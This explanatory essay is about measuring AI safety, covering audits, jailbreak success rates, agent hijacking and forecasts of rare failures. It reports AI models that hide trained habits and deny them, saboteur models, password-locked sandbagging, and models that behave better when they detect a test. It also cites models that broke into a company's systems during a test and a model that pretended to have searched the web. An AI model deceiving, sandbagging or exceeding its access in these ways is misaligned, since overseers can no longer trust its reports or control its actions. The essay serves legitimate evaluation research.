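A positive control measures how often a test finds a fault that is there. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their tests detect those faults.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated investigator could identify models' hidden habits by questioning them. The 56 models had been trained to have habits such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. The investigator identified the habit about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and slightly more than half the time with the best additional tools. These figures are generous because the investigator could make up to ten guesses and scored a hit if any was right.

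Suppose a test detects 37% of faulty models and never raises a false alarm. Faulty models then pass 63% of the time and sound models always pass, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and lowers a 50% suspicion of a fault to 39%. If the test also raised false alarms, a clean result would lower the suspicion by less.

The average hides large differences between faults. The investigator reliably caught models that flattered everyone, because they did so in nearly every reply. Without extra tools, it never caught some of the models trained to argue against AI regulation. Repeating a test won't reveal a fault that the test cannot detect, so a control is informative only about faults that resemble it.

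Anthropic has also tried this on the audits it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence against the other two. By the formula for a run of successes, three detections out of three show only that the detection rate is above 37% (0.05^(1/3)) at 95% confidence. The saboteurs were also easy targets, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

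### When a model recognises the test

A positive control can overstate how well a test works if the real model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

Many models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts internally.

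Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test, but not whether they act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they do not specify which one was measured.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better because of it. For example, a model might fail on 1% of prompts in ordinary use but recognise nine out of ten test prompts and behave perfectly on those. Its failure rate in the test would be 0.1%, so it would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% if it recognised none of them. A model that recognised every test prompt would always pass, however many prompts were used. Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. Li and colleagues note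 that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences.

This problem probably affects jailbreak tests less than tests of unprompted behaviour or ability, because a tester who asks for help with a weapon looks much like a criminal who does. In tests of ability, a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two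 correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but if this team had reported no sandbagging, that would have been very weak evidence that there was none.

After extra training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the method was poor at identifying sandbaggers, but it still works for a tester who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers for now, but caution that a deliberately planted weakness may be easier to remove than one a model develops on its own.

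## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate describes how an AI system performed in one test, so it depends on which goals the testers chose, how they attacked, who judged the answers and how many tries they allowed. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points even if the system stays the same.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at Microsoft, draw a parallel with medicine in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they cover different periods. Medical researchers would be unlikely to make that mistake, but the team found its equivalent in well-known studies of jailbreaks.

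An attack success rate can be treated as an estimate, much as a poll of 1,000 people estimates how a whole electorate will vote. The goals, the conditions of the attack, the standard for success and the rule for combining repeated tries define the quantity that a test estimates. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the two quantities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately. A margin of error doesn't establish either condition, because it covers only chance variation in the sample. A poll of golf-club members can have the same margin of error as a poll of voters, even if the club's members don't represent the electorate.

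### One response against the best of 392

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two ways of attacking Llama 2, an older Meta model. The established method searches for a string of odd characters to add to a harmful request. Huang's team ran the search for 500 steps, took a single response from the model, and counted the attack as successful if that response was harmful. The success rate was 31%.

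Their own method kept the request the same and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program then picked the most promising response for the judge to mark. The success rate was 89%, and the team concluded that their method was more effective.

The first figure is the chance that one response is harmful, and the second is close to the chance that at least one of 392 is. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

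1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Huang's method could have been much weaker on each try and still have scored higher than the established method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given the established method 392 tries as well, using strings from different steps of its search.

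In a rerun of part of the experiment on 100 harmful requests, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. This is possible because the same average can come from different spreads of successes across requests. A model that always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the other 80 has a success rate of 20% whether the attacker tries once or 49 times. A model that answers each request 20% of the time also has a single-try rate of 20%, but after 49 tries per request an attacker will almost certainly have an answer to all 100.

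An official who has only a single-try average cannot work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed. For example, Gray Swan's figure for biological-weapons attacks on Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2% per attempt. After ten independent attempts per goal, the share of goals achieved at least once could be anywhere from 6.2%, if attempts always succeed on a few goals and never on the rest, to 47%, if all goals are equally hard.

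A high success rate can also come from repeated tries rather than from the attack's technique. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per goal, and compared them with a baseline of asking once. Chouldechova's team took the 160 requests from that study and sent each one, without a jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a higher randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a claim that a jailbreak defeats a safeguard should at least come with the result of asking the same question repeatedly without it.

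The number of tries an attack success rate should allow depends on the threat model. Someone running a downloaded model can ask as often as they like, so the rate should count an attack as successful if any of many tries works. If a company suspends accounts after five refused requests, the rate after five tries is more informative, though an attacker may open more accounts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

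Two tests can have the same goals, attacks and number of tries, and still give misleading results because of the judge. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single responses, the rate that the test will report on average is

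expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the test reports success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. Against the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, a reader would wrongly conclude that the first is safer.

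Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates, by turning the formula round:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first system this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%, and the result for the second is also 50%. But researchers have to measure the error rates separately for each system, and they seldom do.

The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova's team cite a study in which Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same jailbreak with two judges. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT.

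### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

A high rate may also come from badly chosen requests. Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, so these rates may not mean the models were very unsafe. One harmless request, in the adult-content category, was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?"

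In the political category, they checked all ten requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as generating campaign materials, which it could truthfully confirm without generating any. Chu's team had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. With requests like these, the figure does not show that the models broke the policy.

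Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has calibrated how hard the requests are. If a model fails on 60% of fraud requests and 20% of weapons requests, its safeguards against fraud may be weaker, or the fraud requests may have been easier to mistake for ordinary ones. The comparison would be sound if testers drew both sets from what users actually ask.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

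In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Within days, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested it. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. Software checked for refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The program succeeded on all 50, at a total cost of under $50.

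The same attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview (Fortune, 2025) and 36% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Capacity Media, *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*). Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, at 96% (Futurism).

Cisco defined the attack success rate as the share of behaviours for which the program found a jailbreak. A model that refused nine versions of a request and answered the tenth would count as failing on that request, so the result does not support Cisco's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Fortune also confused goals with attempts when it described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts.

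Some of Cisco's findings are solid. The 50 successes in 50 attempts against R1 put this program's success rate on HarmBench requests above 94%, at 95% confidence, by the formula for an unbroken run of successes. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, 50 successes against 13, is much too large to be luck. Judge error is also unlikely to explain it. If the two models were equally resistant, the judge would have had to count all of R1's refusals as successes, miss about three quarters of the real successes against o1-preview, or make some combination of large errors.

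The smaller differences are less certain. R1 and Llama 3.1 differ by two requests out of 50, the only two on which the attack failed. If the models were equally resistant, both of those requests would belong to the same model about half the time. The ten-point gap between o1-preview and Claude could also be due to chance. HarmBench mixes chemical weapons with copyright violations, so models with equal scores could pose very different risks. This hardly matters for R1, where the attack succeeded on every request, but for a model with a 26% rate, it could have succeeded mainly on song lyrics or mainly on weapons.

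Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test cannot show this, because it did not compare models that differed only in training method. DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safeguards. Llama's score shows that a model can do almost as badly without DeepSeek's training methods.

At least one Washington think tank seems to have read Cisco's results backwards. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* states that OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Google's Gemini 64%. These are almost certainly attack success rates. Readers who commented under Cisco's post gave ChatGPT's figure as 86% and said GPT-4o had not done much better than DeepSeek's R1. If they were right, GPT-4o blocked only 14%, and an official who relied on CSIS would have seen a large gap between R1 and GPT-4o when Cisco had found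 a fairly small one.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a broader comparison in September 2025 of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

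CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as sorting a user's email, and an attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

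The jailbreak gap is again too large for plausible judge error to explain, but the ratio between the two rates is more sensitive to such error. Suppose the judge catches 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The correction formula then raises DeepSeek's rate from 94% to 99% and lowers the American rate from 8% to about 3%. The ratio rises from about 12 to about 30, while the gap grows only from 86 to about 96 percentage points. The hijacking result, "twelve times as likely," is also hard to interpret because NIST's announcement does not give the underlying rates. They could be 60% and 5%, or 1.2% and 0.1%.

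The two sets of models ran under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) rather than through DeepSeek's own service. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so people normally reach those models through the companies' services, which can add their own filters. The comparison is reasonable for judging what an attacker faces when using each product in its usual form, but it is a poor guide to which company trains its models more carefully or how well DeepSeek's own app is protected.

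Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a similarly broad comment that "PRC models are easier to subvert". Three models from one company are not enough to support claims about Chinese AI, let alone foreign AI, and CAISI itself later found a Chinese model that did much better.

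That model was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. A program that developed new hijacking attacks had more success, though it took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models tested.

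The same model refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, because none of the tasks was overtly malicious. Its safeguards therefore look strong or absent depending on whether a malicious purpose is stated in the requests, and a real attacker has no reason to state one. CAISI also found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the answers, which a rate that counts only compliance would not show.

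CAISI used a different jailbreak for each model in the GLM-5.2 test, which is reasonable for measuring how far an attacker would get by trying the known jailbreaks and keeping the best. One fixed jailbreak would favour any developer that happened to have trained its model against it. But the best score tends to overstate how well a jailbreak works, because it is partly luck. If 30 jailbreaks each truly worked 10% of the time, and a tester tried them all independently on the same 30 requests, the best would score about 22% on average. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by choosing each attack on one set of scenarios and scoring it on another.

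The 2025 figures for DeepSeek are also out of date. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked unchanged. These findings are compatible, since a model can improve on many safety tests and still fail against a known jailbreak.

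### The House report on Chinese models

In a joint report released on 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They want to bar these models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

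The chairmen's case does not appear to depend on the 2025 tests. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Their foreword cites an advisory that three security agencies issued in September 2026, and NIST's finding that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. It also describes breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Most of this evidence concerns what the models can do and how people have used them, and does not rely on the success rates that Cisco and CAISI published.

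One figure in the report does concern safeguards. The refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400 (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The comparison is sound if the requests and the judge stayed the same, because the modification was then the only difference. It also shows that the original safeguards offered little protection against anyone with $4,400 and the skill to make the change. CAISI accordingly describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) found that only one of 37 families of open-weight models had undergone all four kinds of evaluation it recommends.

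Criminals who download a model may remove its safeguards, but barring federal contractors from using the model would not stop them. Hijacking is the more relevant danger for a contractor, which wants its agent to resist attacks and has no motive to remove the safeguards. A model's hijacking rate is best compared with that of the model the contractor would use instead. The House investigation found that companies choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap and easy to customise, so the likely substitute may be an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss rather than GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but NIST's announcement compares DeepSeek's hijacking rate only with that of American frontier models as a group.

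## How often would the failure happen in the world?

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on difficult prompts in early 2026, 21% of the answers broke the company's rule against harassment. In real ChatGPT conversations, the model broke that rule in 63 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 330 times lower. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The rates differ because OpenAI built the test from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

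Dividing every test rate by 330 would not give the real rates, because the gap varies widely between categories.

| Rule broken by GPT-5.4 | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
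| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In the last two categories, the model passed the test and still failed in use. The test also predicted trends poorly. Over three successive releases, the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the test correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven.

Real use is a mixture of ordinary requests and deliberate attacks, so the overall failure rate depends on how common each kind is:

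real failure rate = sum of (share of requests of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a model fails on 20% of hostile requests and on 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. It will fail about 21 times per 100,000 requests if 100 of them are hostile, but only about 1.2 times on average if one is. An official couldn't tell which case applies from an adversarial test, even one that measured the 20% perfectly. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so outsiders can't easily estimate the hostile share or check whether testers' attacks resemble those of criminals.

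### From a failure to harm

A harmful answer does no damage until somebody uses it. For deliberate misuse, the expected extra harm in a year is a product:

expected harm = people who want the harm × share who try it with this system × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × chance of carrying it out × damage

Uplift here means the increase in a person's chance of ending up with a workable plan. Every figure in the table below is invented. The last column shows how the result changes when one factor moves across its range and the others stay at their central guesses.

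| Factor | Central guess | Range | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want to cause the harm | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Share who try it with this system | 10% | 3% to 30% | 3 to 30 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 50% | 25% to 100% | 5 to 20 |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 4 | 0.4 to 40 | 1 to 100 |
| Chance of carrying out the plan | 5% | 1% to 25% | 2 to 50 |
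| Deaths per attack | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 |

With the central guesses, 100 people try and 50 get past the safeguards. Two of the 50 end up with a workable plan they would otherwise have lacked. This leads to one extra attack every ten years, or an average of 10 deaths a year.

Doubling any factor doubles the estimate, so the factors that matter most are the ones people know least about. In this example, those are the number of would-be attackers, the uplift and the damage. The estimate would be 0.0003 deaths a year with every factor at the bottom of its range and 300,000 with every factor at the top, a billionfold difference. A perfect jailbreak test would measure the chance of getting past the safeguards exactly, which would narrow the range to 250 millionfold. The test would narrow the range more if the safeguards might be very strong, because the chance could then be anywhere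 from almost nothing to 100%.

Even a measured factor can be hard to put into the formula, because its effect can depend on what people could already do. In the virus study by the UK AI Security Institute, AI multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 1% of novices would have succeeded without AI, that odds ratio raises the success rate to about 4.5%, an uplift of 3.5 points. If 20% would have succeeded without it, the rate rises to 54%, an uplift of 34 points, which is about ten times as large.

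The factors also depend on each other. An expert is more likely than a novice to defeat the safeguards and to carry out the plan, but probably gains less from the model's help. The formula is accurate only if each factor is measured among the people who got through the previous step, or if an analyst applies the formula separately to each group and adds the results.

Whether failures are independent matters for safeguards too. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attackers let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attackers beat both. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-5.6's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from the filters that check its answers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

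### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model that refuses a request in a test may still answer it once enough users have asked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful output, then look at how the highest probability rises as the set of queries grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability threshold that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *Q*(*n*) by the same number.

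Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the failure one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it one time in a thousand (10⁻³). The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the failure about 3% of the time (10⁻¹·⁵), and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18% of the time (10⁻⁰·⁷⁵). A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

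The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitting the line to the ten riskiest queries in each sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the total probability of all answers that would help an attacker.

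The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a harmful query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Most newer methods count only specific features of the output, keep the prompt fixed or need access to the model's internal workings, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

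### Replaying real conversations

Some failures happen without anyone attacking the model. *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI models, during a test of their cyber abilities, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For failures like this, the right population to study is the mix of tasks that models are ordinarily given.

Williams and colleagues estimate how often a model will fail before it is released. They take real conversations with an existing model, delete everything after a chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies, and the share that break a rule is the predicted failure rate. After release, the team checks the prediction by using the same grader on real traffic.

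In the same 13 cases, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. It was less accurate at predicting the size of a rate. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

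A regulator without access to a company's logs could use a version of the method to make rough forecasts of common failures. When the team replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Deliberate misuse is harder to study this way. The study excluded business customers, software developers who connect to the model directly, temporary chats, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A careful attacker has good reason to be in one of those groups. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but this works only if the AI developer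 knows roughly which conversations are risky.

### How many hours an attack takes

The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is a closer measure of the difficulty an attacker faces. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, which took ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another. More recently, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, The Decoder reports. According to OpenAI, the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. An outsider would probably need longer, because in the GPT-5.6 tests the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it got immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged.

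A single figure can't describe how hard a model is to break, because the difficulty can vary with the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

The figures are also less precise than they look, because each comes from a single search. Suppose testers have the same chance of success in every hour they work. If they succeed after seven hours, the average time for such a search could be anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, two equally strong models would show at least a fortyfold gap, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The institute's finding that testers broke one model with a publicly known trick but needed a new one for the other is therefore at least as informative as the times.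 Searches by several independent teams, each starting from scratch, would give a much better estimate.

Developers do not always publish how many hours a jailbreak takes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't include how much longer an attack takes. OpenAI does report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusal rates don't show whether a persistent attacker would need ten more minutes or another day.

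### Competitions that count every attempt

Public competitions can show how well a large number of attackers do, and good ones also record the failed attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 scenarios, such as one in which a shopping assistant must not sell a gun to a child.

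Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. They succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, and the success rate by target behaviour was 100%, because they eventually got every model to perform every prohibited behaviour they targeted. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

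The prize pool of $171,800 was less than $3 per successful attack, although many participants probably did far more work than the prize money compensated. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Contestants attack because someone has invited them to, so we cannot learn from a contest how many people would attack if there were no prize and they risked prison. In the formula, contest results help us estimate the chance of getting past the safeguards, but not the number of people who try.

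### What developers see in their logs

Developers could in principle count real attempts, because they hold the records. In June 2026, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek on Anthropic's response to a researcher who had shared what appeared to be jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

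If Anthropic was right about the public sources, the uplift and expected harm from those answers were close to zero, however well the jailbreak worked. The usage review is weaker evidence. It found no cases, but the value of that result depends on how often the review would have caught a real one, and an attack that gets past the safeguards may also get past a similar program searching the logs.

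Another difficulty is that the text of a request may not reveal the user's intent. A criminal and a security professional may both ask a model to break into a network. Anthropic notes that the difference between them is who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

When misuse is rare, most flagged requests can be innocent. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Suppose it does equally well in real use, one request in 100,000 is malicious, and it wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000. Among a million requests, it would catch about 8 of the 10 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 innocent ones. Counting every flag as misuse would overstate misuse about a hundredfold. Logs also exclude people who download an open-weight model and run it privately.

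### The attacker picks the input

Many security specialists would object that most of this arithmetic is irrelevant. Attackers search for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random from ordinary traffic, and once one attacker finds such a prompt, others can copy it. A prompt that nobody would type by accident in a billion conversations has a base rate of practically zero until someone posts it online. The next day, thousands of people may be using it, even though the model hasn't changed.

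The contest results support this objection. Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed against one model often worked on others, especially attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful task, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When the team replayed a selection of successful attacks, most models failed on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries, including models that had not been in the contest.

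The objection is right that the failure rate per prompt is a poor measure of deliberate misuse. Estimating how often misuse would happen requires estimating how much time and skill it takes to find an attack, and how many people could and would use it. The objection doesn't apply to accidental failures, for which the rate in ordinary use still matters.

The formula can include copying. In the earlier invented example, 100 people a year try to misuse the system. Suppose only two of them can find a jailbreak for themselves. The chance of getting past the safeguards is then 2%, and the expected toll falls from 10 deaths a year to 0.4. Now suppose one of the two posts the jailbreak online and the developer blocks it after two weeks. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average chance rises to 5.8% and the expected toll to about 1.2 deaths. If the developer never blocks it and everyone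 can use it all year, the expected toll is 20.

So the speed of repair can matter as much as the strength of the original safeguard. This favours models that run on a company's own servers. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported in GPT-5.6, although the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The institute points out that developers of open-weight models cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

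Making attacks harder also delays misuse. Cheaper models eventually catch up with the most capable ones, and some will have weak safeguards. The institute argues that strong defences on the leading models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies know that a dangerous ability exists but few criminals can use it. Software is a partial precedent for counting attackers as well as flaws, because criminals exploit only a small share of discovered flaws.

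The objection is strongest when one successful attack would be catastrophic, others could easily copy it, and nobody can withdraw the model. In that case, a government gains little from knowing that 99.9% of attempts fail.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

Field data can settle most arguments about how often common harms happen. GPT-5.4's harassment rate was measured on about 700,000 conversations, so it is based on roughly 440 cases. The sampling margin of error is about 9% either way, which puts the true rate between 58 and 69 per 100,000 replies if the grader is accurate. A regulator who doubts the figure can ask for a second grader or a new sample, and can find out within weeks whether a change to the model has helped.

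Some failures are serious but still frequent enough to count in the same way. Williams and colleagues recorded disallowed sexual content involving minors in 12.3 of every 100,000 replies.

The rate of AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands is harder to estimate, because there are few or no past cases to count. If the chance of such an attack were 1% each year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years passing without one. If it were 0.1%, there would be a 99% chance. Ten years without an attack would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.91 for the 1% figure over the 0.1% figure, which would hardly help a government decide between them, even though one risk is ten times the other. AI systems would also have changed many times during those years, so the early years would be weak evidence about the latest models.

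For harms of this kind, officials have to estimate each factor separately. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps people with parts of the task, and repeated expert attacks can measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. An AI laboratory cannot measure how many people are able and willing to attack, and police and intelligence services are probably better placed to estimate that number.

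## Can someone else get the same result?

GAO ran each of its chatbot tests once and withheld the prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether a second attempt would have ended the same way. Checking a finding can mean repeating the same attack on the same system, having another team follow the same procedure from the start, or trying the attack on a later version or a similar system. A finding may pass one check and fail another. For example, a jailbreak that works every time may stop working after an update.

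### The same attack on the same system

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

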